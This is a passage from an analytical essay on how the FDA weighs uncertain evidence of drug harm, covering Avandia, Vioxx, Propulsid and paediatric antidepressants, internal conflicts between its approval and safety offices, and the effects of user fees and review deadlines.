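In July 2007 the FDA consulted its outside advisers on the matter. They voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated a higher risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, but the trade publication Pink Sheet (2010) reported that only one of the 23 thought this was enough to end sales. The two votes are consistent because the first was about how likely harm was and the second was about what to do.

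The FDA's own staff also disagreed. Its Office of New Drugs considered the evidence too weak to withdraw Avandia. Its safety office conceded that it had no definitive proof but argued that the harm would be serious enough to outweigh the doubt. FDA scientists had estimated that Avandia might already have caused 83,000 extra heart attacks. Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, kept the drug on sale with a stronger boxed warning. The FDA also required a trial, called TIDE, to compare it with pioglitazone, the other drug of its type on the American market.

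RECORD was too small to settle the question. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), GSK had known since at least 2004 that the trial lacked the statistical power to answer questions about heart safety. GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia* rejects the staff report as inaccurate and unbalanced. In the final results, the estimated risk of a heart attack on Avandia was 1.14 times the risk on other treatments (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both a useful reduction in risk and an increase larger than the one Nissen and Wolski had found. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking Avandia, so FDA reviewers worried that investigators had missed or misreported some events.

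By July 2010 the advisers were more divided about what to do. Woodcock and two other FDA leaders report in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (2010) that 12 wanted withdrawal, 10 wanted restrictions with stronger warnings, 7 wanted only a label change, and 3 wanted no change. On 23 September the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who were already benefiting from it or had no suitable alternative. The same day, the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending sales because it could find no further restriction that would reduce the risk. The FDA's commissioner said the agencies had reached similar conclusions about safety but had different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest disagree, arguing that the American decision implied some patients would still gain more than they risked, while the Europeans could identify no such group.

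Pouwels and van Grootheest also argue that the evidence was barely more certain in 2010 than in 2007. They think the situation changed mainly because regulators could no longer postpone a decision, since RECORD's results were out and the FDA had put TIDE on hold. The FDA then cancelled TIDE, a trial that might have tested the suspicions about the drug, partly because its organisers would have had to tell volunteers of significant concerns about it.

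The FDA also ordered GSK to have outsiders re-examine RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reviewed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and found no significant increase in risk. Of the patients on Avandia, 6.3% had died, compared with 7.2% of the others, according to BioCentury's *Re-adjudication replays RECORD results*. The FDA removed its limits on prescribing in November 2013 and dropped the remaining requirements two years later (FDA, 2015). Nissen called this "regulatory hubris".

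A later analysis did not prove either side right. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used individual records of 21,156 patients from 33 trials. Avandia clearly raised the odds of heart failure, by 54% (14% to 109%), a danger regulators had known about from the start. The estimated increase in the odds of a heart attack was 17%, but the data were compatible with a range from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase.

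If the true increase is that small, the estimate of 83,000 heart attacks was much too high. But the 2010 restrictions were still reasonable given what the FDA knew then. Most patients could take pioglitazone, which had shown no such risk in a large trial, so a false alarm about Avandia would have done them little harm. That argument was nearly as strong in 2007, which suggests the FDA should have steered new patients away from Avandia sooner. The main complication is that by 2010 the FDA was also investigating whether pioglitazone caused bladder cancer.

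### Antidepressants in children

The antidepressant in the New York lawsuit was GSK's paroxetine (Paxil), which had already caused a dispute inside the FDA over evidence. In June 2003 British regulators advised doctors not to give it to under-18s, because trials had linked it to suicidal behaviour. The FDA asked Andrew Mosholder, a child psychiatrist in its safety office, to review the paediatric trials of similar drugs. He found that suicidal events were nearly twice as common on the drugs as on placebo. He wanted the FDA to discourage treating depressed children with any of them except fluoxetine (Prozac), which had the best evidence of benefit. Officials then stopped him from presenting this conclusion at a public meeting of advisers in February 2004.

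They objected to the quality of the data. Companies had classified events inconsistently, and one had counted a girl who slapped herself in the face as suicidal. The FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which children had taken a drug. The new analysis covered 24 trials and about 4,400 patients, and confirmed Mosholder's result. About 4% of patients on a drug had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none of the patients in the trials had killed themselves. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants.

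After a delay of about eight months, the regulator had a more reliable version of the same answer. Checking the data was sensible, but the regulator did not need to withhold Mosholder's finding from the advisers while it did so. It could have presented the finding along with its weaknesses.

Researchers have argued ever since about whether the warning did more harm than good. Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that prescriptions for young people had fallen by about a fifth and that the American youth suicide rate had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004. But the boxed warning came only in October 2004, so it cannot explain most of that rise. In 2014 Lu and colleagues found that antidepressant use among adolescents had dropped by almost a third relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs had increased by about a fifth and completed suicides had not changed. Critics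 replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, most of which involve other drugs or methods. A 2024 review led by Stephen Soumerai, one of Lu's co-authors, concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and probably increased suicidal behaviour.

The findings on treatment are more convincing than those on suicide, because many other things affect suicide rates. Even so, the findings show that a warning can do harm. If it scares patients away from treatment they need, F is larger than regulators tend to assume, and the threshold for issuing a warning should be higher.

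### How long action takes

The best-known figures on delay measure different things. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues measured the time from a new American drug's approval to its first safety event, so their figure of 4.2 years includes the time before anyone suspected a problem. Onakpoya and colleagues measured the time from the first published report of a reaction to the drug's withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but a quarter of those drugs took eight years or more. Regulators also differed widely in what they would tolerate. Of the 462 withdrawn products in the Onakpoya study, 179 left the market in only one country.

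In the same review, 330 withdrawals were based on nothing stronger than case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Only 27 were based on a randomised trial and six on a systematic review. Regulators and companies have often acted on far less than a statistically significant result, though this may be becoming less common. Case reports were the basis for 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s, but for 9 of 26 (35%) among those launched from 2000 to 2008.

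Case reports are persuasive when a reaction is unusual, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young patient. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawing drugs. Case reports are nearly useless for showing that a drug causes heart attacks in elderly diabetics, so regulators need statistics to find such dangers. Waiting for statistical significance is especially harmful in these cases, because a small percentage increase in a common illness can injure more people than a large one in a rare illness.

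Regulators might get evidence sooner from medical records. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched British family doctors' records for signs that Vioxx, which stayed on sale for more than five years, raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Comparing each patient's drug use shortly before one of these events with the same patient's earlier use showed a significant risk within two years of launch. Comparing patients with one another showed it within three years. But the researchers knew which risks to look for. A regulator screening every drug for every illness would face many false alarms.

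### Are regulators too cautious?

Economists who say the FDA is too cautious are usually talking about the approval of new drugs, and the threshold formula partly supports them. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict a trial should be to minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they would accept a 24 to 28% chance of approving a useless drug, compared with the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they would accept only 1.2 to 1.5%. On these figures, applying one standard to every disease makes the FDA far too cautious about some and slightly too lax about others.

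The case against acting early on drugs already in use is that safety warnings can also harm patients, as von Eschenbach feared with Avandia and as may have happened with antidepressants. Warnings may also achieve little, because doctors do not always read them, as the FDA's leaders admitted in 2010. One reply is that regulators can reverse a false alarm, as the FDA did in 2013, but cannot undo a heart attack. This is a good argument for temporary restrictions when patients can take another drug, but a much weaker one when they can't, because untreated illness also does permanent damage.

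A fixed statistical standard gives a company less to dispute than the formula, which requires officials to estimate p, F and M. Such judgements can differ even within a regulator, as when the FDA's two offices drew opposite conclusions about Avandia from the same data. But a fixed standard need not favour the drug. In 2008 the FDA proposed that makers of new diabetes drugs show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 afterwards. Avandia's early trials, with an upper end of 3.6, would not have met either limit.

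The trials were expensive, but in 2015 one of them unexpectedly showed that a newer class of diabetes drugs helps against heart failure, according to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*. The 2008 rule also changed what happens when a trial is too small to settle whether a drug is harmful. A regulator that waits for proof of harm leaves the drug on sale, but under the 2008 rule a new drug stays off the market until the company runs a better trial.

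## When the office that approved a product judges the evidence against it

The threshold formula counts only harm to the public, but officials who act against a drug they approved may also have to admit a mistake. At the FDA, the Office of New Drugs approves medicines and also decides what to do if evidence of danger emerges later. Graham, who worked in the separate Office of Drug Safety, told the Senate in 2004 that this was an inherent conflict of interest and had helped to cause the Vioxx disaster.

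### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was meant to relieve pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis, short-term pain and menstrual cramps. An FDA reviewer had already noted a theoretical risk to the heart and written that only a larger database could settle the question, according to *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the transcript of the Senate Finance Committee hearing at which Graham spoke. Merck, the drug's maker, was by then running a much larger trial, VIGOR.

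VIGOR compared a high dose of Vioxx (50 mg a day) with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that serious stomach and gut problems were about half as common on Vioxx. But 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (about 20 patients compared with 4). Because there was no placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck preferred the second explanation.

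Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Gurkipal Singh of Stanford told the senators that aspirin, whose effect on the blood lasts longer, prevents 20 to 35%. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, Vioxx would still have roughly tripled the risk. Because there were so few heart attacks, the true ratio between the two drugs' heart attack rates could have been as low as about 1.7, but even then naproxen would have needed to prevent around 40%.

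Merck gave the FDA these results in June 2000. The agency consulted outside advisers in February 2001 and changed the label in April 2002, about 22 months after it received the results. In the meantime it sent Merck a warning letter in which it called the company's reassurances about heart safety "simply incomprehensible". The new label advised against taking the high dose for more than five days, but it put the heart risk under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". According to Graham, the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

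Sandra Kweder, the acting director of the Office of New Drugs, defended the agency at the same hearing. She said most patients took 12.5 or 25 mg a day, and that the evidence on those doses had been reassuring. Two trials in elderly people, testing whether Vioxx prevented Alzheimer's disease, had shown no sign of extra heart trouble compared with placebo. A three-month trial in about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis had produced very few heart problems. GAO found that in 2001 the safety office's own staff had concluded that reports from doctors and patients could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among elderly people with arthritis.

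These were fair reasons to doubt that the usual doses were dangerous, but they did not justify such a mild warning about the high dose, since patients could instead take an older painkiller with a drug to protect the stomach.

Meanwhile Graham was working with Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider in California, on a study of its patients' records that took nearly three years. In August 2004 he reported that, compared with the rival drug Celebrex, high-dose Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7, and lower doses by 1.5. He planned to tell a conference in France that nobody should take the high dose.

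Graham said that managers in both offices pressed him to change this conclusion, and that those in his own office threatened to stop him from presenting the work. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he revise it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. This reasoning was backwards, because the FDA should have used the evidence to decide whether to contemplate a warning. Graham still presented his results on 24 August. That month the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in the safety office called Graham's study "a scientific rumor".

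Merck withdrew the drug worldwide eight days later because of APPROVe, a trial which tested whether 25 mg of Vioxx a day prevented colon polyps. Heart attacks and strokes occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, according to the review *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*. That is about one extra event for every 140 patients treated for a year. Because the trial compared Vioxx with placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference.

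### How much harm, and how soon anyone could have known

Graham's Kaiser report estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He told the senators that this was too low. Using the risks found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases and thought 30 to 40% of these people had probably died.

Kweder replied that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and noted that equal proportions of patients had died in both groups in VIGOR. She also said that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a clearly proven benefit for the stomach. The equal death rates offer little reassurance, because a trial with about two dozen heart attacks is far too small to compare deaths from them. But Kweder was right to be cautious about the larger estimates, which apply the results of two trials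 to millions of people who differed from the volunteers in age, health and length of treatment. Even the lowest estimate, 28,000, would be a terrible toll, but the highest is five times as large.

Kweder rejected the claim of pressure, telling the Senate Finance Committee that this was "not the FDA I know". She said the two offices worked closely together and that scientists naturally disagreed. She confirmed that the final decision belonged to the Office of New Drugs.

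Keeping Vioxx on the market for some patients could also have been a reasonable response to the evidence. In February 2005 two FDA advisory committees agreed unanimously that Vioxx, Celebrex and a third drug, Bextra, all raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Most members still thought the benefits outweighed the risks for some patients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. The stronger criticism of the FDA is that it did so little to steer other patients away from Vioxx.

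Later studies suggest that the danger was detectable by late 2000 or 2001. Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib*, pooled the trials in the order they appeared. In the trials that had appeared by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx were 2.3 times as likely to have a heart attack as patients in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). But many of those heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, so this figure does not rule out Merck's explanation.

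In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues looked for the same risk in European health records covering 30 million people. A signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000, when heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use as at other times. This was probably an overestimate, because it rested on few cases and the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. The figure later settled at around 2. Researchers in 2000 would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

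The worldwide database of reports from doctors, patients and companies produced no signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking the drug. About 93% of those heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only once the risk had become public.

A British study by Moslemzadeh and colleagues found the risk from Vioxx within two years of its launch. They describe a Danish study that could have found it within 18 months. The British study compared patients with their own past, which can exaggerate the risk of a drug whose use is rising, as Vioxx's was. The Danish study added a control group to correct for such trends.

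Earlier detection would not by itself have solved the problem, because the FDA already had a strong signal from VIGOR by June 2000. Medical records could have helped the agency interpret that signal, because they allow researchers to compare people on Vioxx with people taking neither Vioxx nor naproxen, which directly tests the claim about naproxen. As Graham told the Senate, one study of this general kind had found by 2002 that naproxen did not affect the risk of a heart attack.

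### The office that decided and the office that advised

After the hearing, Congress asked GAO to examine how the FDA made such decisions. According to GAO's 2006 report, the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million in fiscal 2005, while the Office of Drug Safety had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office had had eight directors in ten years, four of them in an acting capacity.

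The safety office mainly produced "consults", which were written analyses of suspected dangers. Its largest safety division completed about 600 in fiscal 2004. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71% of them, and the division had initiated only 7% itself. Safety staff often ended a consult with a recommendation, such as a stronger warning, but they had no power to carry it out. Some officials in the Office of New Drugs thought safety staff should not make recommendations at all.

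It was often unclear what happened to the safety office's advice. Safety staff told GAO that their consults fell into a "black hole", and the director of the Office of New Drugs admitted that his staff probably did not explain why they rejected advice. When GAO asked for a summary of the safety recommendations made in 2004, the safety office could not provide one because it had not recorded the recommendations. Managers therefore had no systematic way to tell whether anyone had acted on a warning.

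The Office of New Drugs also set the agenda for most meetings of outside advisers. In February 2004 it used this power to keep Andrew Mosholder's findings on antidepressants from the advisers. The directors of the office and the drug centre later told GAO that this was a mistake.

The FDA objected to GAO's description of the safety office as a consultant and called the two offices "co-equal partners". GAO kept the description because the safety office had no power to make decisions. But GAO found that the offices usually agreed, and it did not try to judge who was right when they disagreed. It blamed much of the trouble on the lack of agreed criteria for when a danger called for a new label, a boxed warning or withdrawal.

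### Propulsid

The heartburn drug Propulsid (cisapride) shows how this worked over several years. The FDA approved it in July 1993. In January 1995, according to GAO's chronology, the manufacturer reported that some patients had developed arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm). A safety reviewer found 12 reports of a particularly dangerous kind of arrhythmia, and both offices agreed this was a real concern.

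The first response was quick. In February 1995 Propulsid's label was revised to warn doctors against combining it with certain medicines that raised its level in the body. A boxed warning followed in September, the same month the FDA approved a liquid form of the drug.

In January 1996 a safety epidemiologist analysed 46 reports of serious arrhythmias in patients taking Propulsid. Most of the patients had not been taking the medicines that the label forbade combining with it, which suggested that Propulsid might be dangerous by itself. Many had heart or kidney disease, and the epidemiologist wanted the label to warn about these conditions as prominently as it warned about the medicines. The label did not do so until June 1998, when its boxed warning also began to mention heart problems in patients who had taken none of the forbidden medicines.

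In between, the Office of New Drugs set up a task force in June 1997, with members from both offices. It learned that Propulsid taken on its own had caused abnormal heart readings in 3 of 32 healthy elderly volunteers. In November it asked staff across the FDA's drug centre for advice on several options, including withdrawal. That month the FDA approved another version of Propulsid, a fast-dissolving tablet.

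In December the medical officer responsible for Propulsid in the Office of New Drugs argued for taking the drug off the market. But colleagues who had handled a similar case advised collecting data to show that doctors were ignoring the existing warning. After a meeting with senior managers and a lawyer, the FDA kept negotiating changes to the label instead.

By May 1998 the FDA had 187 reports of heart problems in patients taking Propulsid, including 38 deaths. A study under way in 1999 found that the boxed warning had not significantly reduced prescribing to patients who should not have been taking the drug. In June 1999 a safety epidemiologist suggested that the Office of New Drugs consider withdrawal. The FDA decided in November to hold a public meeting and revised the warning again in January 2000. It cancelled the meeting in March when the manufacturer announced that it would stop ordinary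 sales that July.

More than five years had passed since the first reports. By then, according to the journalist David Willman, the FDA had also received reports of 24 deaths among children under six who had been given the drug, which it had never approved for children. The reports did not prove that Propulsid caused the deaths, but for a heartburn drug, even a modest chance that it did was a strong reason to act.

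The law explains part of the delay. The FDA could not simply order a new label. To withdraw Propulsid against the manufacturer's wishes, it would have had to offer a hearing and defend its evidence there. But this does not explain why 29 months passed before advice from January 1996 appeared in the boxed warning, or why the agency approved new forms of a drug whose safety it was questioning.

### The cost of admitting a mistake

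The formula can include the officials' own stake in the decision. Let R be what they lose, in reputation or self-respect, when they act against a product that they approved. They pay R whether or not the product is really dangerous, because acting already suggests that the approval was wrong. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F + R, while doing nothing still costs p × M. Officials will therefore act only when

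p > (F + R) / (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold for acting was 10%. If the officials' own embarrassment counts as R = 3, the threshold rises to 40%. Suppose the chance that a drug is dangerous is 25%. The public's expected loss is 2.25 if the officials do nothing and 0.75 if they act. But the officials add 3 to the loss from acting, which brings it to 3.75, so they leave the drug alone. If R were as large as M, they would wait until they were certain the drug was dangerous.

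R also affects which action officials choose, because a new warning is much less embarrassing than a withdrawal. In the earlier example, withdrawal was better than a warning once the chance that the drug was dangerous passed about 15%. If R is 3 for a withdrawal and zero for a warning, officials will prefer the warning until that chance reaches about 72%. The result would be much like Propulsid's history, with repeated label changes while the drug stays on sale.

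Officials may also be blamed for waiting, which gives them a reason to act sooner. Suppose they expect to lose another 10 if the drug proves dangerous and they have done nothing. The threshold then falls to (1 + 3) / (1 + 9 + 10), or 20%. A record of ignored recommendations makes such blame more likely, so the safety office's failure to keep one may have made waiting easier.

Economists have described the same problem in banking. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor model a regulator that is supposed to stop banks from taking excessive risks. Some regulators are good at this and others are not, and the public cannot tell which kind it has. When a regulator closes a bank, people reasonably suspect that it had been monitoring the bank badly. A regulator that cares about its reputation therefore keeps failing banks open longer than is best for society. This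 delay occurs without regulatory capture, since the bank does not have to bribe or lobby anybody.

The drug cases fit this account only partly. The medical officer who wanted to withdraw Propulsid in 1997 worked in the office that had approved it. In another of GAO's cases, the Office of New Drugs had approved a higher dose of the cholesterol drug Baycol in July 2000. When the safety office raised reports of fatal muscle breakdown in April 2001, the medical officer agreed at once that they were alarming, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that August. Because the condition is so rare, these reports were much more convincing than reports of heart attacks on Vioxx. The medical officer's quick agreement is consistent with the formula, in which R matters only while the probability of harm is between the two thresholds.

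But disagreement between the two offices does not prove that R caused it. GAO found that they also differed in training and outlook. Staff in the Office of New Drugs were mostly interested in clinical trials and in giving doctors a range of treatments, whereas safety staff studied side effects across the population. In March 2004, for example, safety staff wanted a boxed warning on Bextra because reports of serious skin reactions were 13 times as frequent as for Vioxx. The Office of New Drugs refused, asked for more comparisons, and agreed five months later. Its officials may have been protecting their approval, or they may have distrusted voluntary reports. A better test of R would compare drugs whose original reviewers were still in charge with similar drugs whose reviewers had left.

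### Reforms, and the case against a separate agency

Graham and several senators wanted an independent safety office, and Kweder said she had no objection to one. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, studied the question at the FDA's request. Its 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, recommended keeping both offices in the drug centre but giving them joint authority over action after approval. It also recommended including a member of the safety office on the team reviewing each new drug.

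Congress concentrated on the FDA's powers and data. The FDA Amendments Act of September 2007 let the agency require safety studies of drugs already on sale, as GAO had suggested. The FDA had mostly relied on companies to volunteer, and by one estimate they completed only 24% of the studies they had agreed to between 1991 and 2003. The Act also let the FDA order label changes and restrict how a drug is distributed. In 2008 the FDA set up the Sentinel system, which searches medical and pharmacy records to find dangers sooner. By 2016 it held data on 178 million members of health plans, as Patadia and colleagues report.

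These reforms removed some excuses for delay, but they did not reduce R. The internal changes were more relevant to R, but the FDA made them less consistently. In 2007 it began to track its response to every significant safety issue. But in 2009 it abandoned a draft policy that would have required a meeting on every recommendation for a major safety action, saying that its procedures had changed. That year it also said that planned revisions to its dispute process would not make the process more independent. GAO later accepted that the FDA had carried out this recommendation, citing policy documents from 2012. The FDA also said in 2012 that the safety office now played a prominent part in setting the agenda for advisers' meetings on safety issues.

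The safety office, now called the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, is still in the same drug centre as the Office of New Drugs. The centre's director can settle disputes between them, as Janet Woodcock did over Avandia. The director is responsible for the centre's approvals as well as its safety work, but has usually not reviewed the drug personally.

The case against a separate agency is that nobody can judge a drug's risks without also judging its benefits. Doctors in the Office of New Drugs know the disease, the alternatives and the trials, and a second agency would have to duplicate that knowledge or do without it. The second agency would also have its own bias. If the public blamed it for dangerous drugs but not for the loss of useful ones, it might give F only half its proper weight, which would lower its threshold from 10% to about 5%.

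The arthritis drug Arava, another of GAO's cases, gives this objection some support. In 2002 safety staff linked it to 16 cases of acute liver failure and recommended withdrawing it. A panel of senior FDA staff, including managers from both offices, thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. Outside consultants, including two liver specialists, found some possible cases but no definite ones. The advisory committee then voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. An independent safety agency might have taken a useful drug from patients on weak evidence. But the Office of New Drugs did not let the safety staff present their analysis to the committee.

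A less drastic remedy is to keep both offices and give the final decision to people who did not approve the drug. The FDA came close to this in 2005, when it created a Drug Safety Oversight Board. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or its safety review could not vote on that drug. But the board could only advise the director of the drug centre, and GAO found that by February 2006 it had not handled any formal disputes between the two offices.

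## Regulators funded by the firms they oversee and held to deadlines

Another complaint about the FDA is that drug companies pay for most of its work on drugs. Giving the final decision to officials who did not approve the drug would not address this. Critics made much the same complaint about the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was funded by fees from savings banks and was lenient with the largest of them, Washington Mutual, until the bank collapsed in 2008.

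Critics of user fees often treat three different effects as one. An agency may avoid upsetting an industry it depends on for money. If firms can choose between regulators, each agency may also be lenient to keep their fees. And if the fees come with deadlines, officials may decide before they are ready. Comparing the FDA with the OTS helps to separate these effects, because the FDA has deadlines but no rival within the United States, while the OTS had rivals but no comparable deadlines.

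### The user fee bargain

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay fees and the FDA would in return hire more reviewers and meet targets for speed. The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA could lose the money if it kept missing its targets.

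The targets set deadlines that run from the date a company applies. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) explain in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that by 1997 the FDA had to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress began shortening the standard deadline to ten months. An application that has missed its deadline can no longer count towards the target, so the FDA has much less reason to hurry. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

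Fees will cover 73% of what the FDA plans to spend on human drugs in fiscal 2026 ($1.81 billion of $2.50 billion) and pay for 4,927 of the programme's 6,929 staff, according to the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. In 2012 the share was just over half (Citeline's *FDA's Budget Proposal*). Fees pay for only about 1% of the agency's work on food (FDA, 2026).

The FDA has little financial reason to please any one company by keeping a dangerous drug on sale. In fiscal 2025 a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. One product's annual payment is about 0.03% of the total from these fees. The agency also sets the fees each year to meet a revenue target, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so if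 a drug leaves the market, the other products' fees go up slightly the following year.

The FDA does need the cooperation of the industry as a whole, because it negotiates targets and fees with companies before each renewal. The FDA's web page *PDUFA VIII*, which covers the current round, lists 57 meetings with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with patients' groups and other outsiders by 9 January. Six of the industry meetings were about safety after approval, including funding for the Sentinel medical-records system, so companies were bargaining over how well the FDA could monitor their products.

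The FDA (2026) told patient and consumer groups at a half-hour online meeting on 20 May 2026 that its talks with industry had ended. The agency published the proposed agreement in August and must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The new agreement would keep the existing review times, but it would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

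The fees have probably affected safety work most through the rules on how the FDA may spend them. Until 2002 it could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale, and until 2007 it could do so only for a few years after approval. The law also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviewing drugs. When Congress provides little money, the agency may have to protect reviews by cutting other work, as staff feared in 2025 (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*). These rules help to explain why the Office of Drug Safety was so much smaller than the Office of New Drugs in 2005. Congress had funded quick approvals but not quick warnings, so this could happen without any official favouring a company.

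### Approvals just before a deadline

The best-known evidence that the deadlines do harm is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved earlier or later. The user fee law covered all of these drugs, so fees alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

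The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline approvals as for other approvals (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a new boxed warning were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5), and the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling some form of the drug were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of 97 deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of 216 others.

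The FDA disputed the data. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and colleagues then set out the agency's objections in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

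The correction therefore cut the ratio between the two groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as the corrected one would arise less than once in a hundred such comparisons. But the corrected percentages imply only about two dozen drugs with severe problems in total, so misclassifying a handful can change the estimate a lot.

In a longer analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues began by showing that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and twelve times as likely as in its eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline, which is strong evidence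 that the deadline caused the peak.

They then examined 337 drugs from the years after 1992. Approval in the two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a new boxed warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the increases could be small or very large. Manufacturers were no longer significantly more likely to discontinue a form of a drug approved just before the deadline.

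The difficulty of the cases may not explain why deadline drugs had more problems. The FDA can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one may take until the deadline, but the comparison group also included drugs that missed the deadline, which were presumably harder still. Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs that had taken about as long to review before 1992, and again found more problems among the deadline drugs. Since the FDA did not choose approval dates at random, some other difference between the groups could still explain the results.

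Janet Woodcock replied for the FDA in 2008 that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. The FDA often does refuse in the first round of review, where it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones filed in fiscal 2024. But a reviewer with vague doubts may find a refusal hard to justify. In a survey that the US health department's inspector general published in 2003, 18% of the FDA's drug reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. Staff also described a rush to finish labels at the end of a review. A warning left out in that rush might be added years later as a boxed warning. The FDA had to negotiate such additions with the company until its new powers over labels took effect in March 2008.

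### What faster review is worth

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including Nardinelli, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 user fee law. This is weak evidence that the law did no harm, because the study could easily have missed an effect of the deadlines. On Carpenter's corrected figures, the deadlines would have raised the share of all drugs with severe problems from about 5% to 7.6%. By the earlier formula for trial size, detecting such a rise would take roughly 1,400 drugs in each period, and Carpenter's corrected sample for 1993 to 2005 had 314.

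Patients have gained from faster review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median time to approval at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. It says 70% of new medicines once reached other countries first, whereas about 70% are now approved first in the United States. The Chamber credits the user fee law, but the extra staff may have mattered more than who paid them. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews sped up as the FDA's staff grew, whatever the source of funding.

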